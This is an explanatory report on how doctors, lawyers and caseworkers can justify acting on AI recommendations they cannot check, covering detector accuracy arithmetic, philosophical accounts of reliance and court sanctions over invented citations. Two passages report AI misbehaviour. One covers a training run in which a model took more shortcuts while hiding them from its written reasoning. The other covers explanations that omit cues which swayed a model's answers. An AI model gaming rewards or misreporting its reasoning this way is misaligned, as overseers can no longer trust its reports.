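# How professionals should act on AI recommendations they cannot fully verify

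## What it means to act on a recommendation one cannot check

Professionals in medicine, law, auditing and public administration now receive recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI) systems in their ordinary work. A recommendation is any output that a person may follow, change or reject, such as a flag on a scan, a risk score, a suggested diagnosis, a draft or a proposed action. Verifying it means establishing, with evidence independent of the system, that this particular recommendation is right. Professionals often cannot do that before the decision is due, or at all, but they are still responsible for the result. How serious this problem is depends largely on the job, as three cases show.

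A radiologist in an emergency department has a queue of head CT scans to read. Software has flagged one for a suspected intracranial haemorrhage, which is bleeding inside the skull and can kill quickly, and has moved that scan up the queue. FDA's *Product Classification*, the US device regulator's catalogue, defines this kind of triage software as giving no information from its image analysis beyond the triage and the notification. The regulation behind the entry, reproduced by FindLaw, adds that the software does not highlight any location in the image or remove any case from the queue.

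A lawyer asks a language model to draft a brief and gets one with 25 case citations. The draft reads well, but some of the cases may not exist. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI "hallucinations" (fluent but false output), 1,264 of them from 2026.

A benefits caseworker who opens a housing benefit claim and finds a score marking it as high risk for fraud or error decides whether to start a review of the household. In Britain, a person does make this decision. In an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) said it does not use AI or machine-learning models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. It does use a model to flag requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of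 DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, staff reviewed and rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged as high-risk over three years. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted one deployed model at the DWP and four more in development and testing.

### The answer, the reasons, the inputs and the track record

The most direct check is on the answer itself, and lawyers are best placed to make it because a legal database will usually show within a minute whether a case exists. However, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation can still fail to support the claim attached to it, because the authority comes from the wrong jurisdiction, date or kind of source. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort the errors in real court filings into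 five kinds: a case that does not exist, a name and a reference that belong to different cases, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a real case that does not support the proposition. Looking up the reference catches the first two, but somebody has to read the judgment to catch the others.

The radiologist can check the answer too, by reading the scan, and expert readings are dependable. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026), two senior neuroradiologists read 844 emergency scans from a Danish hospital and agreed on 842. The caseworker could find out whether a household receives the right amount by doing a full review, but the score is meant to limit how many households face that intrusion. Some scores predict future events, so nobody can check them when the decision is made. *Better Together?*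 (2025), a field experiment in child protection, reproduces the screen that workers saw, which showed a risk score for each child on a referral and a chart of how often children at each score level end up in foster care within two years. Even two years later, the outcome is partly the authorities' own decision, so a removal that matches a high score does not prove that the removal was right.

Professionals can get an AI system's answer more easily than its reasons. The triage software is designed to give no reasons. RAPID ICH, the product in the Danish hospital, did slightly more by returning the image slices it had flagged for possible blood, which showed the radiologist where to look but not why. A language model will write out reasons on request, but they are more output from the same system and need checking like the rest. They help when they lead to something the professional can check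 separately, such as a numbered paragraph in a judgment.

Professionals can often check a tool's inputs, by contrast, even when they cannot examine its reasoning. A caseworker may know that the rent figure on file is out of date. A radiologist may know that the patient had brain surgery last year, which matters because 24 of the 203 false flags in the Danish study fell on scans with surgical changes or tumours. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they explained their disagreements with scores by saying the tool relied too heavily on historical data and lacked context. That can be a good reason to depart from a score, but it can also be a convenient one, since every case has some context that the tool lacks. The transcripts do not show which it was.

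The remaining evidence is the track record, meaning how often the system has been right on similar cases. A track record cannot verify any single recommendation, but it may be the only evidence available, and it is often a poor guide to how the system will perform in another place or a later year. For the version of RAPID ICH that the Danish hospital used, US clearance documents reported that the software correctly cleared 94.3% of scans without a bleed. In Denmark the figure was 74%. The housing benefit score also became less accurate. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), a campaign group's account of official data, reports that two in three high-risk cases in the pilot involved a wrong payment, against one in three after three years of use. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and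 error* (2024) reports the same proportion, based on figures released under freedom of information law.

A new version of a system may also do worse than an old one. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The rate of false citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If these errors were independent, a draft with 25 citations at the 6.57% rate would have about a four in five chance of containing at least one false citation. Leading systems also fail at some tasks that are simpler than those they do well, which is why the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes their abilities as "jagged".

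### Why the check is out of reach

People say that they "cannot verify" a recommendation in several quite different predicaments, and the sensible response differs with each.

Sometimes verification is impossible because the predicted event has not happened yet, as with the child-protection forecast, and more time or money on the day would not help. The worker can still examine the inputs, ask how accurate past scores have been, and prefer a step that does little damage if the forecast proves wrong, such as a visit before any harsher measure.

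In an emergency, a patient whose scan has been flagged by an AI may need a decision before the radiologist's reading arrives. It then makes sense for the doctor to act provisionally while the check continues. Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025) pool the results of 45 studies in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*. They suggest that, in groups of patients in whom bleeds are common, doctors could call a neurosurgeon or give drugs that reverse blood thinners while they wait for confirmation. Only the call to the neurosurgeon can be cancelled if the radiologist finds no bleed.

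The lawyer's trouble is mostly cost. Every citation in the draft is checkable, but reading 25 cases takes hours and the best databases charge for access. Liu and colleagues found lawyers telling courts that they had lacked the time, and found too that newer models put more citations into each document and draw them from less familiar cases. Cost has a remedy that delay does not, which is to have less to check. A lawyer who can afford to read ten cases can file a brief that cites ten. (Courts and professional rules also limit how far cost can excuse a lawyer who files the other fifteen unread.)

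Finally, the person may lack the skill to check the recommendation. An emergency physician with no training in radiology could study a flagged scan for an hour and learn little that is reliable, so the right response is to find someone who can read it. That person need not be very senior. In the Danish study, one first-year radiology resident found 95.2% of the bleeds and correctly cleared 90.8% of the other scans, compared with 87.3% and 74% for the software. One resident's results are weak evidence about residents in general. Antulov and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors without radiology training gained most from a bleed-detection tool, but those doctors are also the least able to notice when the tool is wrong.

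### Ways of going wrong

Over-reliance means accepting recommendations that one should have rejected, and it takes two forms. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when the radiologist reports a bleed where the software has flagged a harmless calcium deposit, or the lawyer files the invented case. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist skims a scan the software has cleared and misses a five-millimetre bleed. Omission errors are easy to forget because nothing appears on the screen and the person does not feel they have followed a recommendation. Both errors often stem from automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants and to discount contrary information. Experimenters have measured this bias in several professions.

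Under-reliance means rejecting recommendations that one should have accepted. A radiologist makes this mistake when she dismisses a correct flag because the last six were wrong.

An override is a professional's decision against the recommendation, whether or not that decision is right. Some overrides protect the patient from the system's mistake, while others are under-reliance, so override counts alone are difficult to interpret. Alhasan and colleagues report that radiologists disagreed with commercial bleed detectors in 13.4% to 22.7% of cases, depending on the product, and they take the lower rates as a probable sign of fewer false alarms. But the rates would also be low if radiologists had stopped questioning the software. Wildeman's caseworkers seldom changed a decision to fit the score, which was under-reliance only if the scores were better than their decisions.

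### What a flag is worth, and what a clearance is worth

Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 head scans through a bleed detector, and 200 of them (2%) show a bleed. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the real bleeds, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it clears 95% of the scans without one. These figures are illustrative, but the sensitivity and specificity are close to Alhasan and colleagues' pooled estimates for commercial systems, which are 89.9% and 95.1%.

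| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the scan | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| System clears the scan | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the table's columns, starting from the patient's true condition. The radiologist doesn't yet know that condition and starts from the AI's result, so she needs the rates calculated across the rows. Of the 670 flags, 490 are wrong, so the false discovery rate, the share of positive findings that are wrong, is 73%. Of the 9,330 clearances, 20 are wrong, so the false omission rate, the share of negative findings that are wrong, is about 0.2%. Someone who hears "90% sensitive and 95% specific" and concludes that a flag is at least 90% likely to be right has mistaken a column rate for a row rate.

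A flagged patient still probably has no bleed, while a cleared patient almost certainly has none, mainly because bleeds are rare. Before the software ran, the odds of a bleed were 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by 18 (90% divided by 5%), which gives 18 to 49, or a probability of 27%. A clearance divides them by 9.5. A flag therefore shifts the odds more than a clearance does, but from a very low starting point.

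How often flags and clearances are wrong depends on how common bleeds are among the patients scanned. Alhasan and colleagues put the share at roughly 35% in high-risk groups such as trauma patients. Among 10,000 patients with that rate of bleeds, the same detector would produce 3,150 true flags and 325 false ones. Only 9% of flags would then be wrong, but the share of clearances that are wrong would rise to about 5%.

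Results from working hospitals show the same pattern, usually with worse numbers. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) covers 61,704 scans that radiologists read remotely for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Bleeds appeared in 2.7% of the scans, and only 21.1% of the software's flags were right. The software missed 384 bleeds among the scans it cleared, a false omission rate of about 0.7%. On a further 5.48% of scans, it returned an error and so gave no recommendation, according to the study's data sheet, *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024). In the Danish hospital, 21.3% of flags and 98.6% of clearances were right.

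Flags can be right much more often than this. In *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*, a study of 4,203 scans at a Florida hospital, 81% of the flags from a system called Viz.ai ICH were right. Its 98% specificity kept false flags down, but that only partly explains the result. With the same accuracy, slightly more than half of the flags would have been wrong if only 2% of the scans had shown bleeds. By back-calculation, roughly 9% of the hospital's scans showed bleeds.

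The low false omission rate can also mislead, because it describes cleared scans as a group, and most of those were never in doubt. A patient with a bleed has a one in ten chance of being cleared by the illustrative system, so a radiologist who stopped reading cleared scans would send away 20 patients with bleeds. False flags do harm too, though less per scan. In the Veterans Affairs study, radiologists spent an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds on a falsely flagged scan and 8 minutes 38 seconds on a correctly cleared one. Some of that extra minute may be due to the scans rather than the flag, because the calcifications and old surgery that set off the software also make a scan slower to read.

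Outside medicine, people often have figures for only part of such a table. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 with search tools as a citation checker, and it found 84.4% of the errors they had planted in legal briefs. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of its alarms that were right, was 55.0%. Together, these figures imply that only about four in ten of its alarms were right. For the housing benefit score, the published figure is a false discovery rate of about two-thirds, which covers only flagged claims. We can't tell from it how many wrong payments are among the claims the system did not flag, and the DWP could find out only by reviewing a sample of them.

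## What can justify relying on a recommendation

A flag that is right 27% of the time can justify reading a scan sooner, but it falls far short of justifying an operation. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, distinguish being justified in believing a system's result from being justified in acting on it. Their example is an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Two doctors may both accept the prediction and both put safety first, yet one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The algorithm's accuracy cannot settle that disagreement, but it is relevant to whether either doctor should take the prediction seriously in the first place. Some writers think that a professional needs to know the system's reasons before taking its prediction seriously,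 and others think that good test results are enough. Another view compares the system to an expert witness, and a fourth compares it to a colleague giving a second opinion.

### Understanding the reasons

The most demanding view is that nobody should rely on a recommendation in a serious matter without understanding the reasons for it. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) quotes at length the philosopher Scott Robbins, who gives the ethical argument. A refused loan can change a couple's life, so the lender must make sure the refusal was not based on something improper, such as race. Deleting race from the data does not guarantee this, because a system can reach much the same result from a postcode and the name of a university. Comparing refusal rates across groups may expose the pattern, but the lender still won't know what drove a particular applicant's score.

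Reading a model can also reveal that it predicts something other than what the professional needs to know. Researchers predicting deaths from pneumonia found that their data made patients with asthma look safer than average. The data were accurate, but hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A doctor who used a score based on these data to decide whom to send home would have sent home people in danger. Testing the score on past patients would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the extra care. The researchers preferred a model they could read and correct to a more accurate neural network. A label saying "risk of death under usual treatment" would also have prevented the misuse, but someone would first have had to notice that it was needed.

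Treatment recommendations raise a further difficulty because they contain value judgements. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical system that recommends chemotherapy. The recommendation may be based on the judgement that a longer life is worth a good deal of pain. If the patient and doctor cannot see that judgement, they cannot ask whether the patient shares it.

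How much this view asks professionals to give up depends on the task. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a readable model can often find the same patterns as an opaque one, and that she had not yet come across a high-stakes use that needed a complete black box. Ross, who also quotes her, replies that equal performance is not guaranteed. Rudin's argument is strongest for scores calculated from a modest number of recorded facts, such as those used in benefits and child protection, where an agency could reasonably ask its supplier for a formula that staff can read. Nobody has a comparable formula for reading a head scan or drafting a brief.

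### Why an explanation may not show the real basis

Suppliers of opaque tools often add an explanation, such as a heat map over a scan, a list of factors that raised a score or a paragraph of reasons. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes a distinction by Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues between explaining an opaque model in this way and using one that people can read directly. An "interpretable" model is itself a transparent function, whereas an "explainable" model remains a black box, with a second, simpler function that approximates its outputs for the reader. If the second function matches the black box in 95% of cases, then in the other 5% the reader sees reasons that lead to a different answer from the one the system gave. Even when the answers match, the two functions may have reached them in different ways.

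Durán and Jongsma go further, arguing that a heat map doesn't prove what happened inside the system, because the program that drew it is also opaque and may have ignored variables that mattered. They also hold that testing can justify trust in an opaque program, which weakens the objection, since the same reasoning applies to a program that produces explanations. The practical difficulty is finding something to test the explanations against. A hospital can check a diagnosis of bleeding by finding out whether the patient was bleeding, but it has no independent record of what a neural network relied on.

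To test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer, researchers can add a cue favouring one answer to a question and see whether the model's answer changes. In experiments on earlier language models, the answer often changed, and the model then gave an argument for it that didn't mention the cue. A lawyer who asks a model to confirm that a clause is unenforceable might therefore get an answer influenced by the wording of the request, with reasons that seem to be based entirely on the law.

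Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well on a task without doing what it was meant to require, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage from Google's safety report reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

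In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The penalised run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It is still a warning to anyone who judges a system by how its reasoning reads, because this model's reasoning would have looked cleaner at the end of training than at the beginning.

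Explanations can still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve a doctor's working knowledge of a system and help the doctor justify a decision. It also claims that explanations can make doctors and systems more accurate together, which experiments would have to test. How useful an explanation is depends largely on what the professional needs it for. A lawyer who can read the cited paragraph doesn't need to know whether the model relied on it. A child-protection worker who reads that earlier referrals raised a family's score is in a weaker position, because she can confirm that the referrals happened but not that they raised it.

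### Tested reliability

Doctors have often used treatments that nobody fully understood. They prescribed aspirin for pain for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Some other treatments did harm despite a persuasive theory. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In a trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took large doses of beta-carotene developed the disease more often than those who did not.

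These cases support the view that careful testing matters more than explanation. If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic tools because nobody can interpret how it works, some patients will go undiagnosed. Under the most careful version of this view, professionals may use a system only for the tasks on which it has been tested, much as a drug's label names the conditions it treats. This version also requires comparing the system with what professionals achieve without it.

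Durán and Jongsma apply to medicine a theory of this kind called computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek had worked out earlier for computer simulations. On this account, a doctor is justified in believing an AI system's result if the system is a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. More precisely, the next results from a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than those from an unreliable system that has been right so far by luck. Four kinds of evidence help to tell the two apart:

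- Verification and validation, which compare the system's outputs with known solutions and with data from the world.
- Robustness analysis, which asks whether a result reflects the core of the model or some accident of how its makers built it.
- The history of the system's successes and failures in use.
- The judgement of experts in the field.

A flag from the bleed detector fails the definition's "most of the time" requirement, because most flags in the illustrative hospital were wrong. Yet a flag is plainly worth having, since it raises the chance of a bleed from 2% to 27%. The solution is to claim only that the test results justify the radiologist in believing that this patient has roughly a one in four chance of a bleed, not that the patient is bleeding. She can then decide what to do at those odds.

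Véliz and colleagues accept that reliability can support belief, but they argue that accuracy records can hide some errors. If a system exaggerates how dangerous a tumour is, a surgeon may remove one that would never have harmed the patient, and the operation will look like a success. They think only randomised controlled trials would reveal the overtreatment. Accuracy records for child-protection scores have the same weakness, because the outcomes depend partly on the authorities' own decisions.

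They also point out an apparent inconsistency in Durán and Jongsma's article, which argues that trust does not require transparency but later calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. The first claim is easier to defend, because a blind test of accuracy works equally well on a system whose workings nobody can interpret. In a 2025 review of the arguments for and against requiring explanations, Blackman finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

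### Relying on it as one relies on an expert

Few professionals run these tests themselves. An emergency physician who trusts a bleed detector is trusting a manufacturer, a regulator and perhaps a hospital committee, much as a patient trusts a doctor without being able to follow the medicine. Ross bases an account of justified reliance on this resemblance. It draws on the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in 1985 that a layperson can have good reason to believe an expert without having examined the evidence or being able to judge it, or perhaps even understand it. Ross thinks the belief is reasonable because institutions verify expertise, for example through licensing and board certification. People ask for transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, and Ross thinks other signs could serve the same purpose.

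Alvin Goldman's 2001 work on choosing between experts, which Ross cites, suggests that a layperson can consider the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, and the experts' credentials, interests and track records. Track records are the easiest of these to apply to AI systems. Interests also apply, since a manufacturer's study of its own product deserves more caution than a hospital's study of it. Agreement between two systems is harder to interpret, because systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Arguments are a poor guide for the same reasons that written explanations are poor evidence of how a system reached its answer.

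Despite the comparison, Ross would accept opaque AI in serious matters only if neither people nor transparent models have done the task at the required scale, transparent models could not practically do it, and nobody can explain the opaque system in the time available. Ross expects many systems already in use to fail these tests. A bleed detector meant to replace radiologists would fail the first, because radiologists already read every scan. A detector used to sort the queue within moments of each scan, at any hour, has a stronger case.

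Hardwig's conditions also allow a person to defer only if they have not done the inquiry and could not do it. An emergency physician with no training in radiology fits that description, but a radiologist can read the scan and so cannot justify relying on the software in the same way.

### Treating it as a second opinion

A radiologist might do better to think of the software as a colleague who has looked at the same scan. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, start from medical practice, where a patient or doctor may ask for a second opinion, or a rule may require one. German breast cancer screening, for example, automatically sends the first doctor's diagnosis to another expert. When two equally qualified doctors draw different conclusions from the same evidence, which philosophers call peer disagreement, each has a reason to be less confident.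 The doctor in charge must then justify her final diagnosis, and she can do so by discussing the evidence with the other doctor.

An AI system offers no reasons that a doctor can challenge in this way, so Kempt and Nagel deny that it is a true peer. They propose a "rule of disagreement" that still uses its accuracy. If the system confirms the doctor's diagnosis, she doesn't have to do anything more. If it contradicts her, she must get a second opinion from another doctor.

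The rule is attractive because it gives the doctor a clear duty without requiring her to understand the software. It can also take up a lot of radiologists' time. In the Danish hospital, the software wrongly flagged 203 of the 844 scans and, by back-calculation, missed about eight bleeds. A radiologist who read every scan correctly would have disagreed with the software on about a quarter of them, and the rule would have required a second radiologist each time.

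Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object to the other half of the rule. They argue that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does, because a doctor and a system may reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence. They say a consistent rule would require another doctor in both cases, so the software would save no time. They see this as a possible reason to reject the rule.

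The value of agreement depends on whether the doctor and the software tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that a doctor is as accurate as the illustrative detector, and that 2% of patients have a bleed. If she reports one, the chance that she is right is 27%. If the software flags the same scan and its errors are unrelated to hers, the chance rises to 87%. If it errs on exactly the scans where she errs, the chance stays at 27%. A calcium deposit that resembles blood can mislead both of them. The doctor may also lose her independence by looking at the software's result first. Kempt and Nagel warn in a companion piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), that a physician could work backwards from the machine's diagnosis to her own. Agreement can therefore be evidence, but Jongsma and Sand are right that the doctor needs a reason to treat it as confirmation.

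### When the test results do not fit the case

The patient may belong to a population unlike the one in the tests. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A population can also change while the system stays the same. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that learns to associate severe cancer with a postcode that has a toxic factory. If the factory shuts down five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep overestimating residents' risk.

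A doctor who could read that model might spot the postcode and discount it, so understanding has a real advantage here. Reliability testing would catch the error only if someone repeated the tests after the closure. A regulator's certificate would still look valid. The second-opinion rule would help if the doctor had formed her own view first, although she might not know about the factory either.

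The system may have changed since it was tested. Véliz and colleagues note that many algorithms, unlike aspirin, change as they receive new data. GPT-5.1 produced more false citations than GPT-4o had, so a lawyer's good experience with the older model was a poor reason to trust the newer one. Such changes weaken all four approaches. People who understood the old version must study the new one, and a certificate or a long record of agreement describes software that is no longer running. A human expert's licence is safer in this respect because a person's skill rarely changes overnight. Tests can be reused after an update, though. A hospital can keep a few hundred scans with known answers and run them through each new version before anyone relies on it.

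Unusual patients are harder to deal with, because even current, local figures are averages. Suppose that 5% of the scans in the illustrative hospital come from patients who have had brain surgery, and that the detector correctly clears only 60% of the scans without a bleed in this group. Its overall specificity could still be 95% if it cleared about 97% of the other scans without a bleed. If 2% of the scans in each group are of patients with a bleed, and the detector finds 90% of them, a flag means a 27% chance of a bleed on average across the hospital, but 37% for an ordinary patient and 4% for someone who has had brain surgery.

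Almost every patient is unusual in some way, so a professional needs more than a general sense that a case is special to discount a recommendation. A difference is a good reason to do so if it is known to cause errors in this system, as surgical changes did in the Danish hospital, or if it clearly affects the outcome and the system had no information about it.

The main justification for relying on a recommendation is that its source is reliable. An expert's credentials are evidence of reliability that other people have gathered, and a second opinion from an inaccurate source deserves little weight. Understanding the system also helps the professional see when its test results do not apply and what values a recommendation assumes, which average accuracy cannot show. Where nobody can understand the system, the nearest substitute is a good record of the kinds of cases in which it fails.

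### The evidence for relying on one recommendation

Suppose that a man of 70 who takes blood thinners arrives in an emergency department at night after a fall. Software flags his head scan for a bleed, and the radiologist's reading will take another 40 minutes. The emergency physician has to decide whether the flag justifies calling a neurosurgeon now. She cannot research the software at the bedside, so the hospital should have most of this evidence ready before the shift begins:

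1. Validation on similar cases. The most useful figures come from this hospital, or one with similar patients and scanners, and cover people with head injuries. Where 35% of patients have bleeds, about 91% of the illustrative detector's flags are right. With the lower accuracy that the Danish hospital measured, the figure would be about 64%, which is still ample reason for a phone call.
2. The current version. The figures should describe the software now running. If the supplier has updated it, someone should have repeated the test on stored local scans.
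3. Complete inputs. The physician should confirm that the scan belongs to this patient and that the software processed all of it. She should also know what it did not take into account. A detector that analyses only images knows nothing of the blood thinners, which make any bleed more dangerous.
4. Known failure types. The hospital should tell staff what commonly causes false flags, such as calcium deposits, tumours and earlier surgery, and which bleeds the software tends to miss. The physician can then look in the patient's record for an operation on the brain.
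5. A route for correction. The radiologist's reading must reach the physician directly, and she must be able to cancel the call if the scan shows no bleed. Someone should also log the false flag, so that the hospital's next set of figures includes it.

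## What professional rules and courts require of the person who acts

The emergency physician had good grounds for calling a neurosurgeon about the flagged scan. But if calling leads to harm, her licensing board will ask what she did with the flag, and it won't let her blame the software. Lawyers, auditors and public officials face the same question from their own regulators and courts. Most of these duties are much older than AI. They differ mainly in how fully anyone can meet them. A lawyer can establish for certain that a case exists, but a doctor can rarely be sure that a diagnosis is right.

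### Lawyers

US lawyers must follow the conduct rules of the state that licenses them, and nearly all states model theirs on those of the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' body. Formal Opinion 512, which the ABA's ethics committee issued in July 2024, explains how the model rules apply to generative AI. It is advisory, but it is the natural place to start.

Under the rule on competence, a lawyer doesn't have to be an expert in AI but must reasonably understand what the particular tool can and cannot do. How much of the output she must check depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts need not read them all if she has already tested the tool herself on some of them, comparing its summaries with the originals and finding them accurate.

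The committee is stricter about anything a lawyer gives to a court. Under the duty of candour, a lawyer must not make a false statement of law to a judge and must correct any she has already made, so the committee expects lawyers to review AI-generated citations and analysis before filing them. The rules on supervision make partners responsible for setting policies and training staff, and a lawyer who delegates a draft remains responsible for it. The State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance* treats software in much the same way, on the view that competence includes supervising "technological agents".

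Some states have since added AI to the rules themselves. Colorado was the first, in January 2026, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). Its modest amendments state that using AI doesn't reduce lawyers' responsibilities, including the duty to exercise independent judgement for the client. California has considered going further, with proposed changes to six rules that were still far from final in May 2026, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). A literal duty to verify every output would rule out the ABA's shortcut with the contracts.

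Florida chose a narrower duty that is easier to enforce. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a document filed in a Florida court certifies that every legal authority in it exists and is accurately cited (Jones Day, *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification*, 2026). The rule replaced differing local orders on AI and covers both lawyers and people who represent themselves. A judge can respond to a false certification with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

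In England and Wales, the leading authority is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before advising a client or addressing a court. Those sources include the government's free database of legislation and the National Archives' free database of judgments. Lawyers who rely on someone else's research have the same duty, as they would if a trainee had done it.

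### The cases on invented citations

Courts first confronted the problem publicly in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York claim against an airline. A lawyer filed material written with ChatGPT, and neither his opponents nor the judge could find seven of the cases in it. When the judge ordered him to produce them, he asked ChatGPT for their text and filed that too. He had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and got the answer yes. In June 2023 Judge Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyers' mistake was to look for confirmation from the system that had produced the error, and then to stand by the cases after others had questioned them. The judge did not condemn the use of AI itself.

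In *Ayinde*, a trainee barrister representing a homeless man in a claim for temporary housing cited five cases that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real dispute about a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor asked for copies, the claimant's lawyers dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI, and the High Court could not establish where the cases came from. The court found grounds for contempt proceedings against her but did not bring them, partly because she was so junior. It referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators.

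In the same judgment, the High Court dealt with *Al-Haroun*, a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank. A judge's assistant had checked 45 citations and found that 18 referred to cases that did not exist. The solicitor had taken the citations from research his client had done with AI tools. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge the lawyers were sending it to, which persuaded the High Court that the solicitor had not known it was false.

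In 2026, American appeals courts repeatedly addressed lawyers' duty to verify their filings. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for filing an AI-drafted brief without verifying it and for giving evasive answers afterwards. The Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers whose filings contained more than two dozen fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. The same court later held in *United States v. Farris* that lawyers must verify citations whatever tools they use, according to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

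Courts have also suspended lawyers. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit sanctioned two immigration lawyers over briefs with nonexistent cases, misattributed quotations and gross misrepresentations of real cases. According to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*, the lawyers had blamed typing errors and repeatedly denied that AI was responsible. They eventually accepted that their brief writers had probably used it without permission. The court ordered each lawyer to pay $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals then suspended one of them from practising before the immigration courts for the same period.

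Days after the Ninth Circuit's order, a federal judge in Mississippi found invented citations in the briefs of both sides in a dispute over a lawyer's fees. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that she removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from her district for two years. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court thought a federal prosecutor's conduct would ordinarily deserve a serious sanction, but it only reprimanded him publicly because he had already suffered professionally. The most severe recent outcome is an indefinite suspension in Ohio, covered in Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). When asked for four missing cases, that lawyer sent 1,395 pages of other material. She had also neglected several clients, one of whom won $625,000 from her for malpractice, so the suspension is weak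 evidence of the penalty for fake citations alone.

In most of these cases the judges were punishing both the failure to check and the conduct that followed. The High Court lists a prompt, full and truthful explanation among the factors that affect its response. But candour does not fully protect a lawyer. The court in *Al-Haroun* referred the solicitor to his regulator even though he had apologised without reservation and reported himself.

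The most widely used count comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who keeps a database of court decisions about invented material. It held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). But the quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools.

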